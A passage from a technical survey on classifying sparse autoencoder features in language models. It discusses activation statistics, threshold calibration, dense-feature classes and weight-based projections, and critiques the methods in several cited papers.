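$$\text{gap} = \frac{v_1 - v_2}{v_1}$$

The gap is meant to show whether a feature responds much more strongly to one token than to any other, but the definition allows both activations to come from the same token. A feature that fires on "bank" at 10.0 and again at 9.9 has a relative gap of 0.01 and fails a cut-off of 0.3, even though a good detector should fire consistently on its token. Comparing the strongest activation on the top token with the strongest on any other token would make more sense.

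Entropy can also be computed over groups of tokens instead of single tokens. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) does this for a model that reads medical records, whose tokens are codes for things such as laboratory tests, drugs and diagnoses. At layer 0, 45.7% of features fired on only one type of token. By layer 6, the average feature fired on 29.9 types, and only 4.4% of features were confined to one clinical category. But 61.9% still drew more than 80% of their activations from a single category, and 92.2% drew more than half. So most features fired on more types of token by layer 6 but still mainly within one category, which token counts alone would not have shown. The categories are coarse, though, so a feature that fires on thirty unrelated drugs would count as coherent.

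### Telling a suffix from a topic

High entropy means only that a feature fires on many different tokens. Gerasimov and colleagues found that entropies fall mainly into a low group and a high group. The high group appears to include both features for concepts that many words can express and features for spelling fragments that occur in many words.

For example, a feature for words ending in "-tion" and a feature for medicine might each fire 1,000 times in a corpus of 1,000 passages of 100 tokens. Each feature's firings are spread evenly over 50 different tokens.

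| | Suffix "-tion" | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Activation density | 1% | 1% |
| Token entropy | 5.6 bits | 5.6 bits |
| Share on top token | 2% | 2% |
| Passages with at least one firing | 630 | 40 |
| Average run of consecutive firings | 1.0 token | 3.0 tokens |
| Firings on words ending in "-tion" | 98% | 4% |

Only the last three rows distinguish the two features. If the 1,000 firings landed at random, about 632 passages would contain at least one. The suffix feature fires in close to that many because words such as "station" and "motion" turn up in all kinds of text. The medical feature's firings all fall within 40 passages.

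Run length needs a correction for density, since a feature that fires at random on half of all tokens will often fire twice in a row. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) divides the average run length $\bar L$ by the length expected from random firing. For density $\omega$ the expected length is $1/(1-\omega)$, so the normalised run length is $\bar L(1-\omega)$. It is 0.99 for the suffix feature and 2.97 for the medical one.

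*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) offers some evidence that features that stay active longer are more closely related to meaning. Its SAE learns a separate coefficient for how long each feature stays active. The example features from the most persistent 1% responded to coherent subjects, while those from the less persistent half responded to local strings, syntax or repeated templates. All the examples had explanations that scored well, so they may be cleaner than typical features.

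Run length can also be misleading. A topic feature that fires only on technical terms may never fire twice in a row, so the count of passages is also worth keeping. A rare word split into four tokens can produce a run of four, and features that track position in the text can fire in long runs too.

### Comparing firing inside and outside a kind of text

Researchers who want features for a particular subject or activity often compare two sets of texts. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, did this for written reasoning. They took each feature's highest activation in each text, then computed Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages in units of the pooled standard deviation:

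$$d = \frac{\bar a_{\text{in}} - \bar a_{\text{out}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}$$

For each combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset, they kept the 100 features with the highest $d$. In the main experiments, the average $d$ of each group ranged from 0.68 to 1.04, which by convention is a medium to large effect. Many studies would have classified these as reasoning features on this evidence alone.

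Ma and colleagues took ordinary web text and inserted a few of the tokens on which each feature fired most strongly. In some versions they inserted short phrases, or tokens with their usual preceding context. They classed a feature as at least weakly token-driven if its activation rose by at least 0.2 standard deviations and the rise was statistically significant. Between 45% and 90% of the candidate features qualified, depending on the model, layer and dataset. This count is generous because it uses each feature's strongest result from several kinds of insertion. Counting only rises of at least 0.8 standard deviations gives a share of 23% to 66% in the main experiments. Even so, a few words such as "wait" or "let's" can explain much of what a comparison between reasoning and other text picks up.

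For 248 of the features that did not respond to inserted tokens, a language model spent up to ten rounds searching for counterexamples: text without reasoning that activated the feature, and paraphrases of reasoning text that did not. Ma and colleagues classified none of the 248 as genuine reasoning features. This is evidence against the claim that any of them represents reasoning as such. But the test is severe, and a feature that fails it could still track reasoning fairly well in ordinary text and be useful for detecting it.

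A simpler measure of the same type is the specialist score, which a self-taught researcher used to explore GPT-2 small. It counts the texts in a category on which a feature's activation reaches 5.0 and subtracts the number of texts outside the category on which it does. The score is easy to read but depends on how many texts are inside and outside the category. With 10 texts inside and 60 outside, a feature that reaches 5.0 on all 10 and on 10 of the others scores 0, the same as a feature that never fires. Comparing the share of texts in each group that reach the threshold, here 100% and 17%, avoids this problem.

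### Testing form against meaning

A direct way to separate meaning from wording is to write the same thing in different forms and see which features fire on all of them. The GPT-2 small study did this with sums, written as "2 + 2", "two plus two" and "the sum of two and two", and with other subjects, such as code and its description in plain English. It took the five features with the highest specialist scores for each version, then measured the overlap between versions as the number of features shared divided by the number of distinct features across both. Two sets of five with one feature in common therefore score 1/9, or 0.11. At layer 11, the average overlap between versions of the same material was 0.13. For simple sums, one feature specialised in the symbols and another in both worded versions.

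The result changed when the comparison included all 24,576 features. The average cosine similarity was 0.50 between texts with the same subject in different forms, and 0.14 between texts on different subjects. The higher similarity could come partly from vocabulary, because many of the matched texts also share words. The two worded versions of a formula both contain "sine" and "theta", and some casual messages differ only in whether they have emojis. The comparison is therefore not enough to conclude that the most selective features track form while the full set tracks meaning.

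To classify a single feature this way, it helps to vary form and meaning separately. If a feature fires on "2 + 2" and "7 + 5" but not on "two plus two", it responds to notation. If it fires on all three, it might still respond to anything numerical, so the test also needs texts with numbers but no addition, such as "room 22". Ten or twenty such sets of texts are better than one, because a feature can fail to fire on a particular phrase for unrelated reasons.

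Grammatical categories raise the same problem, since a feature that seems to respond to prepositions may respond only to "of". Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*. They ran about 252,000 tokens of text through Llama-3-8B and trained a simple classifier to predict each word's part of speech from the SAE features active at layer 30. The classifier was right 88% of the time. As a control, they gave each word type a random part of speech, so that "of" might always be labelled a verb, and trained the classifier again. Accuracy fell to 54%, whereas a classifier that had only memorised the words would have done equally well on the random labels.

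One of Bondielli and colleagues' baselines, a classifier that used only the model's initial embeddings, also reached 88%. These embeddings contain the word and nothing about its neighbours, which makes it hard to accept the paper's conclusion that word identity plays a minor role. The random labels rule out pure memorisation, because they destroy whatever nouns or verbs have in common, but they don't show that the features use context. A better test would use words whose part of speech varies, such as "drink" in "to drink" and "the drink".

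The study also gives reason not to look for a single "noun feature". Bondielli and colleagues needed 34 features to cover 95% of nouns and 60 to cover the same share of proper nouns. These groups also fired on other parts of speech. Their average distinctiveness was 0.27, where 1 means that a group fires only on its own part of speech and 0.06 is chance.

### A decision procedure

The statistics above can be turned into a series of tests, starting with those that take the least compute and are most reliable. Each feature goes through the tests in order until it passes one. The thresholds here are starting values to be adjusted on the calibration part of the reference sample.

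| Step | Test | Category |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fires fewer than 50 times | Too rare to classify on this corpus |
| 2 | Fires on more than 10% of tokens | Dense, needs separate tests |
| 3 | At least 80% of firings are on one token, ignoring capitals and leading spaces | Exact token if it fires on at least 80% of that token's occurrences, otherwise token in context |
| 4 | At least 80% of firings are on words with the same stem, ending or type of character | Word family or spelling |
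| 5 | Normalised run length is at least 2, or firings fall in fewer than half as many passages as chance would give | Wider context, such as a topic |
| 6 | None of the above | Possible concept, needs matched texts or a human rater |

The feature that fires 90 times on " bank" and 10 times on " banks" reaches step 3, where its category depends on how many occurrences of " bank" it misses. The suffix feature stops at step 4 and the medical one at step 5. A feature for "bank", "lender" and "credit union" will often reach step 6, because it has no dominant token or shared spelling and fires on isolated words. Step 6 also collects features with no pattern at all, so its total is not a count of concept features.

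Step 4 needs a comparison with the corpus, since a program that tries hundreds of endings will find some that are common everywhere. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* provides a suitable measure, the relative activation frequency, which is the share of firings that fall on a category of token divided by that category's share of the corpus. If 80% of a feature's firings are on words ending in "-tion" and such words make up 2% of the corpus, the ratio is 40. If 80% are on lower-case words, which might make up 75% of the corpus, the ratio is barely above 1, and the pattern mostly reflects how common those words are.

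### Setting the thresholds

Small changes to a threshold can greatly change how many features fall into a category. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* counts single-token features in GPT-2 small under four sets of rules.

| Minimum gap ratio | Minimum lexical purity | Token must begin a word | Features found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | No | 7,171 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | No | 4,227 |
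| 0.3 | 0.6 | Yes | 364 |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | Yes | 148 |

The largest drop comes from requiring the token to begin a word, which excludes fragments such as "ically". Whether to require this depends on what counts as a token feature, which tuning cannot determine. The paper gives the 364 features as 1.48%, but it divides a count from all twelve layers by the 24,576 features in one layer. The correct share is 0.12% of all 294,912 features.

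The paper describes its cut-offs as conservative, partly because the 99th percentile of the gap ratio in random data is 0.77. That figure is evidence against the claim, because the cut-off of 0.3 is far below it and random data can pass easily. Most of the strictness must therefore come from the other two requirements.

Fixed cut-offs make results comparable as long as the activations have a similar scale and distribution, but they can fail badly on a different family of SAEs. The same rules found almost no single-token features in Llama Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, because a conversion step had altered the distribution of activations. A second method, based on the weights and a percentile calculated for each layer, found 2,872 such features. All of them fired on the expected token at least once in a sample of 4,096 sequences.

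Percentile thresholds adapt to each layer, but they always select the same fraction of features. The top 1% of a layer with 32,768 features is about 328 features, even if the layer has no single-token features. A second, absolute requirement, like the one in the weight-based method, reduces the risk of such false positives. Because the fraction is fixed, a percentile also cannot be used to compare how common a category is in two layers.

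Clustering removes the need to choose a cut-off for each statistic. A program groups features with similar values, and a person or a language model then names the groups. But the clusters may not match the categories in the codebook, and a two-dimensional plot can make them look more separate than they are.

If there is a reference sample, the most direct approach is to choose the thresholds that best reproduce the human labels. Suppose people have labelled 200 calibration features, 40 of them as "exact token". Requiring a top-token share of at least 80% correctly identifies 36 of the 40 and wrongly includes 6 of the other 160. The balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on the two groups, is (0.90 + 0.96) / 2, or 0.93. Raising the threshold to 95% identifies only 28 and wrongly includes 2, for a balanced accuracy of 0.84. The stricter rule has lower balanced accuracy, but more of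 the features it selects are correct (28 of 30, compared with 36 of 42), so someone who wants examples to study may prefer it.

A small classifier, such as a shallow decision tree, can choose all the thresholds together and find combinations that a person would miss. But it needs enough examples of each category, including the rare ones, and it can overfit to the layer or corpus in the sample. For a reference sample of a few hundred features, a short list of rules with tuned thresholds is usually easier to check and nearly as accurate.

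### Six kinds of dense features

Features that fire on more than 10% of tokens, called dense features, need their own tests because their top-activating examples rarely suggest a meaning. They seem to reflect something in the model that is active most of the time, although some researchers have regarded them as a fault of SAE training and tried to remove them. The evidence comes from layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B, where Sun and colleagues removed the dense features' directions from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned far fewer dense features. Removing the directions of an equal number of other features had no such effect.

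Many of these features come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. An SAE activation cannot be negative, so it takes two features to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative, one for each sign. In one pair, one feature fires on words that carry much of the meaning, and the other fires on proper nouns and function words such as "the" and "in".

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense features into six classes, each with an automatic test.

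| Class | What the feature tracks | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation with that distance above 0.4 or below −0.4 |
| Context-binding | The idea currently under discussion | When amplifying the feature changes the topic of the model's continuation, the change goes the expected way more than 75% of the time |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next token | More than 20% of the encoder direction lies in the output matrix's ten weakest directions |
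| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90% of the 100 most promoted or most suppressed tokens start with the same character |
| Meaningful-word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Part of speech predicts firing with an AUC above 0.75 |
| Principal component | The main direction in which activations vary | Cosine similarity above 0.75 with that direction |

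Only the position and meaningful-word tests rely on records of the model's activity alone. For position, Sun and colleagues projected the model's activation vector onto the feature's decoder direction at every token, including tokens where the feature does not fire. They compared the result with the token's distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the text. They used line breaks as a stand-in for new paragraphs. The paragraph features they examined did not respond to extra line breaks inserted into a text, so those features probably track real changes of paragraph.

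The AUC in the meaningful-word test compares whether the token belongs to one of those parts of speech with whether the feature fires. Because both are yes-or-no values, the AUC equals balanced accuracy, and 0.5 is chance. Many dense features in early layers reach about 0.8, which is a clear tendency with many exceptions.

Context-binding features are hard to fit into any fixed list of categories. One pair of features at layer 12 seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Amplifying a feature moved the model's continuation towards the idea linked to that feature in the same text. A language model judged the result unclear in at most 5% of cases when it compared the continuation with examples from that text, but in 53% to 80% of cases when the examples came from other texts. If this interpretation is right,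 the feature keeps the same function while its subject changes from text to text, so a statistic calculated over a whole corpus will make it look meaningless.

Some features pass two tests, most often those for sentence and paragraph position, so Sun and colleagues give precedence to the test they trust more. They describe the cut-offs as reasonable choices for illustration. Fewer than half of the dense features they studied have an explanation, so the procedure also needs an "unexplained dense" category.

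### Sorting features for a benchmark and a prompt filter

*ContextBench*, the benchmark by Graham and colleagues, shows how far numerical rules go in practice. Density has numerical cut-offs, but the researchers placed features on the other two scales, vocabulary diversity and locality, without publishing any. Most of the 27 combinations contain between 4 and 8 features. The largest, with 21, is for features of medium density that fire sharply on a narrow set of tokens. (The published counts add up to 207, two more than the 205 features in the benchmark.)

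Graham and colleagues used several methods to write text that activates a chosen feature, and compared the result with the strongest activation in ordinary text. Their two improved methods gained most on features with a diverse vocabulary, so the classification had some predictive value, though density and locality mattered less. One explanation is that a feature for a single word leaves little room for improvement once the word is in the text, while a broad feature can respond to combinations that rarely occur in ordinary text.

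The benchmark also includes a feature whose Neuronpedia explanation misled GPT-4o when it tried to write activating text. The feature fires mostly on the number "1". Counting the feature's top tokens would probably have revealed the error.

*LLMSymGuard* relied more on statistics to sort features. Aswal and Hudelot trained an SAE with 8,192 features on the first attention layer of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model, using 1,500 harmful prompts. They discarded features with low average activation, which left 473. For each remaining feature, they calculated four statistics on the 100 tokens with the highest activations: token entropy, lexical diversity, the share of very common words such as "the", and average token length. A plot of these values showed two clusters. GPT-4.1 labelled the features from the same tokens, and its labels largely matched the clusters. The result was 339 "junk"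 features, which fire on punctuation, common words or boilerplate, and 134 "rich" ones, which fire on words with a clear theme.

The split is plausible but weakly supported. Aswal and Hudelot call the match between clusters and labels satisfactory without giving a figure. GPT-4.1 labelled the features using the same tokens that produced the statistics, so the two methods are not independent. No human labelled a sample. One would also expect word-level features in a model's first layer, so the high share of junk is weak evidence about other layers.

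One filter blocked a prompt when at least eight rich features fired strongly on the same token. It caught 79% of harmful prompts and wrongly blocked 22% of safe ones. The filter used only rich features, so this result doesn't show whether separating them from the junk made any difference. Function words and boilerplate might also help identify harmful prompts, especially when they follow a template.

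### Errors in the counting

Many mistakes happen before anyone chooses a threshold. The researcher who explored GPT-2 small reported and corrected two of them. In one, the program had added padding tokens to shorter texts so that it could process texts of different lengths together, and the analysis counted the padding as text. A feature that fires on 5 tokens of a 10-token sentence has a density of 50%, but padding the sentence to 40 tokens reduces it to 12.5%. Padding also lowers averages, and it affects short texts most. After the researcher excluded the padding, specialist features appeared in five of the seven text categories at layer 6 and in all seven by layer 11.

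The other mistake was to average a text's activation vectors and then run the SAE on the average. Suppose a feature needs an input above 5 to fire, and a text of four tokens gives it inputs of 9, 0, 0 and 0. Encoding each token first gives activations of 4, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 1. Averaging first gives an input of 2.25, and the feature does not fire. With a ReLU, averaging first can never give a higher value than encoding first, so the error can only understate a feature's activity. It does so most for features that fire on one word in a long text.

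In SAEs that keep only the $k$ largest activations, averaging before encoding can also make a feature fire when it doesn't fire on any individual token. Suppose $k = 1$, and features A, B and C have the values 10, 6 and 0 on one token and 0, 6 and 10 on another. A fires on the first token and C on the second, but the averages are 5, 6 and 5, so only B fires on the average. Once the researcher encoded each token before averaging, all seven categories had at least one specialist from layer 6 onwards.

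Features that respond to the first position in a text can also be misclassified. Bondielli and colleagues noticed that some features which seemed to respond to pronouns were firing on "I" at the start of short test sentences. When they put "1." in front, the features fired on the number instead. The first five steps of the procedure above would not catch such a feature, so it would be classified as a possible concept. Leaving out the first token, or checking how often a feature fires there, prevents this.

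The researcher called the specialist score's cut-off of 5.0 somewhat arbitrary. Applying it to every feature and category seemed to make it fair, but a fixed cut-off is easier to reach in later layers, because the strongest activations in GPT-2 small were two to three times as high at layer 11 as at layer 6. This may account for part of the apparent growth in specialists with depth. Repeating the analysis with a separate cut-off for each layer would show how much.

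Even correctly counted statistics can mislead if the corpus contains too little or too much of a subject. If a subject accounts for one token in 200,000, the 3.1 million tokens behind a GPT-2 small dashboard contain about 16 tokens on it. Even if a feature for that subject fired on all of them, it would stop at step 1 of the procedure, and its token entropy could not exceed 4 bits. Too much of one subject can make many features appear to respond to it. Of the 134 rich features in *LLMSymGuard*, 131 fired strongly on prompts from the category "Illegal and Dangerous Activities". Aswal and Hudelot take this as a sign that the features respond to several things, but also note that a large share of the prompt labels belong to that category. One of their junk features fires on "here", a word from the fixed opening they added to every prompt. Running the same features on ordinary text would show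 which patterns come from the prompts rather than the features.

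## Classifying features from model weights

A program can also classify features without running any text through the model. Multiplying the model's weights by the SAE's gives an estimate of which tokens activate each feature and which tokens it promotes. This avoids errors from an unrepresentative corpus. It works well for features tied to particular tokens but poorly for features that depend on context.

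### Projecting a feature onto the vocabulary

The promoted tokens on a dashboard come from the logit-lens projection, the product of a feature's decoder direction $d$ and the model's output matrix $W_U$. Its input-side counterpart multiplies the encoder direction $e$ by the embedding matrix $W_E$, which holds the vector that the model first assigns to each token:

$$s_{\text{out}} = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(d) \qquad\qquad s_{\text{in}} = W_E\,e$$

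"Norm" is the rescaling the model applies just before the output matrix. The input side also gives one score per vocabulary token, and tokens with high scores are likely to activate the feature.

Feature A in the example at the start had encoder direction (1, 0), bias −0.5 and decoder direction (1.2, 0.6). Suppose the embeddings of " bank" and " shore" are (2, 1) and (0.2, 1.5). Their input-side scores are 2 and 0.2. Adding the bias gives 1.5 and −0.3, so " bank" activates the feature and " shore" doesn't. Suppose also that the output matrix has (1, 0.5) for " loan" and (−0.5, 1) for " river". Ignoring the rescaling, their output-side scores are 1.5 and 0, so the feature detects " bank" and promotes " loan".

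For a GPT-2 small SAE with 24,576 features and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, one projection takes about a trillion multiplications, which a modern GPU finishes in about a second.

The output-side projection is an approximation for two reasons. The model rescales the whole activation vector, to which many features contribute, whereas the projection rescales one direction by itself. The projection also ignores what later layers do with the feature's output. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish et al., 2026) describes a partial remedy, the tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer. But learning the correction requires text, which gives up the main advantage of using weights.

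### Partition, suppression and prediction features

Dashboards also include a histogram of all of a feature's output-side scores. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) used the shape of this distribution to classify neurons. In the same year, two researchers applied the idea to SAE features at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, and later weight-based classifiers build on their work.

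They used three statistics. Standard deviation measures how widely the scores vary. Skewness is positive when a few scores lie far above the rest and negative when a few lie far below. Kurtosis is high when a few scores are extreme in either direction, and is 3 for a bell curve. The table gives the values for some artificial features with a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens.

| Scores | Standard deviation | Skewness | Kurtosis |
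|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens at 1, the rest at 0 | 0.10 | 9.8 | 98 |
| 10 tokens at −1, the rest at 0 | 0.10 | −9.8 | 98 |
| Half at 0.5, half at −0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |

The first row shows an extreme prediction feature, which promotes a small set of tokens and leaves the others alone. A real example is feature 5382, which promotes verbs ending in "-ing". The last row shows a partition feature, which splits the vocabulary in two. Feature 4467, for example, promotes tokens without a leading space and suppresses those with one.

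The second row is a suppression unit of the kind Gurnee and colleagues found among neurons. One such neuron makes tokens containing an open parenthesis less likely. Suppression neurons fire far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. A neuron that suppresses years is therefore active mostly where a year is plausible, and the researchers suggest that it reduces the model's confidence. The suppression features at layer 8 look different because they have negative skewness but low kurtosis. In this they resemble lopsided partition features, and the boundary between the two classes is unclear. The researchers published no cut-offs for the classes and did not count how many features belong to each.

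They also used a method from genetics to test whether features promote sets of tokens chosen in advance. A program goes down a feature's ranked list of tokens, raising a running total at each token in the set and lowering it at every other token. A high peak means the set is concentrated near the top of the list. The top tokens of feature 89 suggest that it promotes pairs of capital letters after a space, but this test showed that it promotes all-capital tokens in general.

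The results depend on the quality of the word sets. The program that compiled the list of "-ing" verbs wrongly included "Viking" and "String". One feature scored highly for boys' names but also promoted titles such as "Mr" and often fired on punctuation after "he" or "his".

### A classifier based on three measures

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Yiting Liu and Zhi-Hong Deng use the projections to decide whether a feature is "semantic", meaning that its top tokens form a coherent group. They started with 23 measures and kept three that are only moderately correlated.

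The first is spelling similarity. To score each pair among the top ten tokens, the method divides the number of single-character edits needed to turn one into the other by the length of the longer token, then subtracts the result from 1. "http" and "https" differ by one edit in five characters, so they score 0.8. By the published formula, "HTTP" scores 0 with both "http" and "https" because every character differs. The three pairs average 0.27, which is still above the cut-off of 0.195 for Gemma-2-9B.

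The second measure is the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of the top ten tokens, which can pick up related words with different spellings. The third, top-100 entropy, converts the 100 highest scores into shares that add up to 1, then applies the entropy formula used earlier for firings, but with natural logarithms. It is near 0 when one token dominates and reaches its maximum of ln 100 (4.605) when all 100 score the same.

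A feature has to pass all three tests. Liu and Deng set each cut-off at the median for one layer, using a layer two-thirds of the way through the model for the output side and an early layer for the input side, and applied the same cut-offs to every other layer. To see how much the choice of cut-off mattered, they repeated the count with looser and stricter percentiles. The table gives the average share of features that passed and the median entropy cut-off expressed as an effective number of tokens (out of 100).

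| Projection and model | Calibration layer | Effective tokens at median cut-off | Pass at 25th percentile | Pass at median | Pass at 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output, Gemma-2-2B | 16 | 1.8 | 50.4% | 24.0% | 9.9% |
| Output, Gemma-2-9B | 27 | 1.7 | 50.5% | 25.6% | 10.0% |
| Output, Llama-3.1-8B | 20 | 18 | 33.4% | 20.8% | 6.9% |
| Input, Gemma-2-2B | 3 | 99.96 | 48.8% | 24.7% | 2.7% |
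| Input, Gemma-2-9B | 6 | 99.98 | 44.9% | 25.2% | 4.5% |
| Input, Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 99.2 | 12.5% | 8.9% | 3.2% |

About a quarter of Gemma-2's features pass all three tests for being semantic, but this figure mostly reflects the choice of the median as the cut-off and the correlation between the tests. It doesn't show that a quarter of the features are semantic. With cut-offs at the median, half the features in the calibration layer pass each test by construction. If the tests were unrelated, 12.5% would pass all three, and if they ranked features identically, 50% would.

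Comparisons between layers are more reliable. The output-side ranking of layers by pass rate hardly changed between the 25th and 75th percentiles (the rank correlation with the median version was at least 0.95). The input-side ranking was less stable, with a correlation as low as 0.72 for Gemma-2-2B.

On the input side, passing the entropy test does not show that a feature focuses on a few tokens. A feature can pass even if its scores are spread almost perfectly evenly over 100 tokens. This is probably because the input-side projection involves no rescaling, so the scores are small and converting them to shares barely separates them. The test still ranks features by how concentrated their scores are.

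### Checking the classifier

Liu and Deng asked a language model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, whether each feature's top five tokens shared one coherent meaning, without showing it the classifier's labels. For each projection and model, they used eight layers, and from each layer they took 1,000 features that passed all three tests and 1,000 that failed all three. The language model's answers matched the classifier's labels for 90% to 94% of features, with a mean kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.83.

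This sample leaves out every feature that passed one or two tests, which are the hardest to judge. The classifier calls them all non-semantic. Suppose a quarter of features pass all three tests, a quarter fail all three and half are borderline, and the judge agrees with the classifier on 91% of the clear cases. Kappa for the clear cases alone is 0.82. For the whole population, it depends on how many borderline features the judge finds coherent:

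| Borderline features the judge calls coherent | Agreement on all features | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.5% | 0.88 |
| A fifth | 85.5% | 0.66 |
| Half | 70.5% | 0.41 |

Kappa could therefore be slightly higher than the published figure or much lower. The medians fall in the middle of continuous distributions with no natural gap, so it would be surprising if the judge rejected nearly all the borderline features. A random sample from each layer would settle this.

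The judge's input also contained only tokens that the classifier had already used. Its instructions counted spelling variants, translations and close families of words as coherent, much as the classifier's definition does. The judge's agreement with the classifier therefore shows that three numbers can replace a reader of token lists, but it can't show that the feature fires on related text or that the model uses the feature to predict those tokens.

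In the second check, Liu and Deng directly tested the features' effect on predictions. They took up to 100 semantic features from each of 16 layers in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They ran the model on each feature's top-activating example up to the token where the feature fired most strongly, set its activation to zero, and measured the change in the score of its most promoted token. They then did the same with a control feature that had failed all three tests, fired at the same position and had a decoder direction of similar length. The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The median effect was between 0.8 and 7.1 for semantic features and between 0.02 and 0.13 for controls.

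These results are good evidence that the promoted tokens are real effects of the features, but the comparison exaggerates the gap between semantic and control features. The researchers measured both features on the semantic feature's best token, which there was no reason to expect the control to affect. They also matched the lengths of the decoder directions but not the activations. A feature's contribution grows with its activation, and they chose text on which the semantic feature fires strongly. If the semantic feature's activation is 40 and the control's is 2, removing the semantic feature takes away 20 times as much. Changes across the whole vocabulary were also larger for semantic features, which partly addresses the objection about the choice of token but not the one about activations.

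The removal test applies only to the output side, because removing a feature's contribution can't show what activated it. The natural check for the input side is to run the predicted tokens through the model and see whether the feature fires.

### Why the pattern across layers depends on the model

In both Gemma-2 models, the share of semantic features is high in the first layers, falls in the middle and rises again towards the end, with nearly the same curve for both projections. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two projections give opposite trends. The output-side pass rate is near zero in early layers and climbs to over 50% in the last, while the input-side rate is very high at first and negligible after the first third of the model.

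Liu and Deng attribute this to whether a model has tied embeddings, meaning that it uses the same matrix to read tokens and to predict them. Gemma-2 has tied embeddings, and Llama-3.1-8B does not. Separate matrices can be almost unrelated. In an untied version of OLMo-1B, Lopardo and colleagues found that a token's input and output vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.012. A feature in an early layer of Llama that detects " bank" can therefore have a clear input-side projection and a meaningless output-side one. In Gemma-2, the same kind of feature also appears to promote " bank", because both projections use the same matrix.

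If so, the two ends of Gemma's U contain different kinds of features. The input and output scores in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* support this. In the first half of Gemma-2's layers, the tokens a feature promotes mostly match what activates it, and in the last third they mostly match what it makes the model write. One layer 8 feature has variants of "primary" as its top tokens, but amplifying it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Amplifying a layer 22 feature with variants of "hair" as its top tokens made the model write about hair. Both token lists are coherent, but only the second matches the feature's effect.

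Even in a tied model, the two projections would differ if the SAE's encoder and decoder directions for each feature differed. In Gemma-2-9B's SAEs, the cosine similarity between these directions averages about 0.8, falling to about 0.55 in early layers, and in Llama's SAEs it is much lower. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) suggests that when features point in similar directions, each encoder direction moves away from its decoder direction so that the feature does not respond to its neighbours.

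Comparing Gemma with Llama cannot separate these causes, because the models and their SAEs differ in many ways. A better test would be to train identical SAEs on the tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B. Some evidence comes from *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025), which looked for features that respond to specific tokens in three models. These features were rarer in the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and of Llama-3.2-1B, which has tied embeddings according to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026). GPT-2 small also has tied embeddings but showed no such dip. Tying can explain why both ends of the U appear in one projection, but the dip must have another cause.

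Part of the answer may be that features in the middle layers do more to direct attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. Liu and Deng multiplied each decoder direction by the matrices that determine which tokens the next layer attends to, and simulated how the feature would distribute its attention over all the features in the SAE. They called a feature a query specialist if ten features together received more than 95% of its attention in at least one attention head. 54% of features in Gemma-2-9B are query specialists, but only 10% in Llama-3.1-8B. In at least 93% of pairs, removing a query specialist changed the head's attention more than removing a control. The simulation is artificial because only a small fraction of features fire together in real text, but it shows that a feature can have a definite function even when the tokens it promotes are incoherent.

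### Features that weights describe badly

A feature that fires on "bank" only in financial text has a misleading input-side projection. The token " bank" may well come first in the projection's ranked list, but the list won't show that the feature doesn't fire on river banks, because the embedding of " bank" is the same for both senses and the model uses earlier words to tell them apart. Features for topics and for positions in the text have the same problem, and their lists often don't contain even one informative token.

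Golimblevskaia and colleagues measured how often token lists are enough. They studied transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict the output of one part of a layer. Their program used the weights to find tokens that stood out for each feature, then ran those tokens through the model and kept only the ones that activated the feature. It found at least one such token for 59% of features in GPT-2 small, 33% in Gemma-2-2B and 25% in Llama-3.2-1B. Even these features often fired on other text. Features without a validated token also tended to get poor descriptions from methods based on activating text.

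On the output side, the projection covers only the next token, but a feature can influence a longer phrase. One feature in *Circuit Insights* fires on words such as "on" and leads the model to write "the basis of". The projection would also make some influential neurons look unimportant. Gurnee and colleagues found one in GPT-2 medium that has almost no direct effect on the relative scores of tokens. It acts through the rescaling step, where a large contribution shrinks all the others and makes the model less certain.

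### When to use weights

Weights indicate a feature's effect on the output better than activation statistics do, especially in later layers. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compared descriptions written from the tokens a feature promotes with descriptions written from the text that activates it. The descriptions based on promoted tokens were generally better at predicting the effect of amplifying a feature, and those based on activating text were better at predicting what activates it. For 100 Gemma-2 features on which both descriptions passed both tests, the researchers judged the two descriptions similar for 41% and unrelated for 13%. For the rest, one description was broader or each covered a different aspect of the feature.

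Weights are also useful when a feature has never fired. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 Gemma-2 features that Neuronpedia listed as dead and wrote about 1,600 prompts for each, using the tokens the feature most promoted and suppressed. Of the features from SAEs trained on the model's main activation vectors, 62% activated on at least one prompt. The figure was only 9% for SAEs trained on the output of the model's MLP layers (the parts of a layer that process each token separately). With so many attempts, random tokens would probably have activated some features too, but the result is a reason to try promoted tokens before concluding that a feature is dead.

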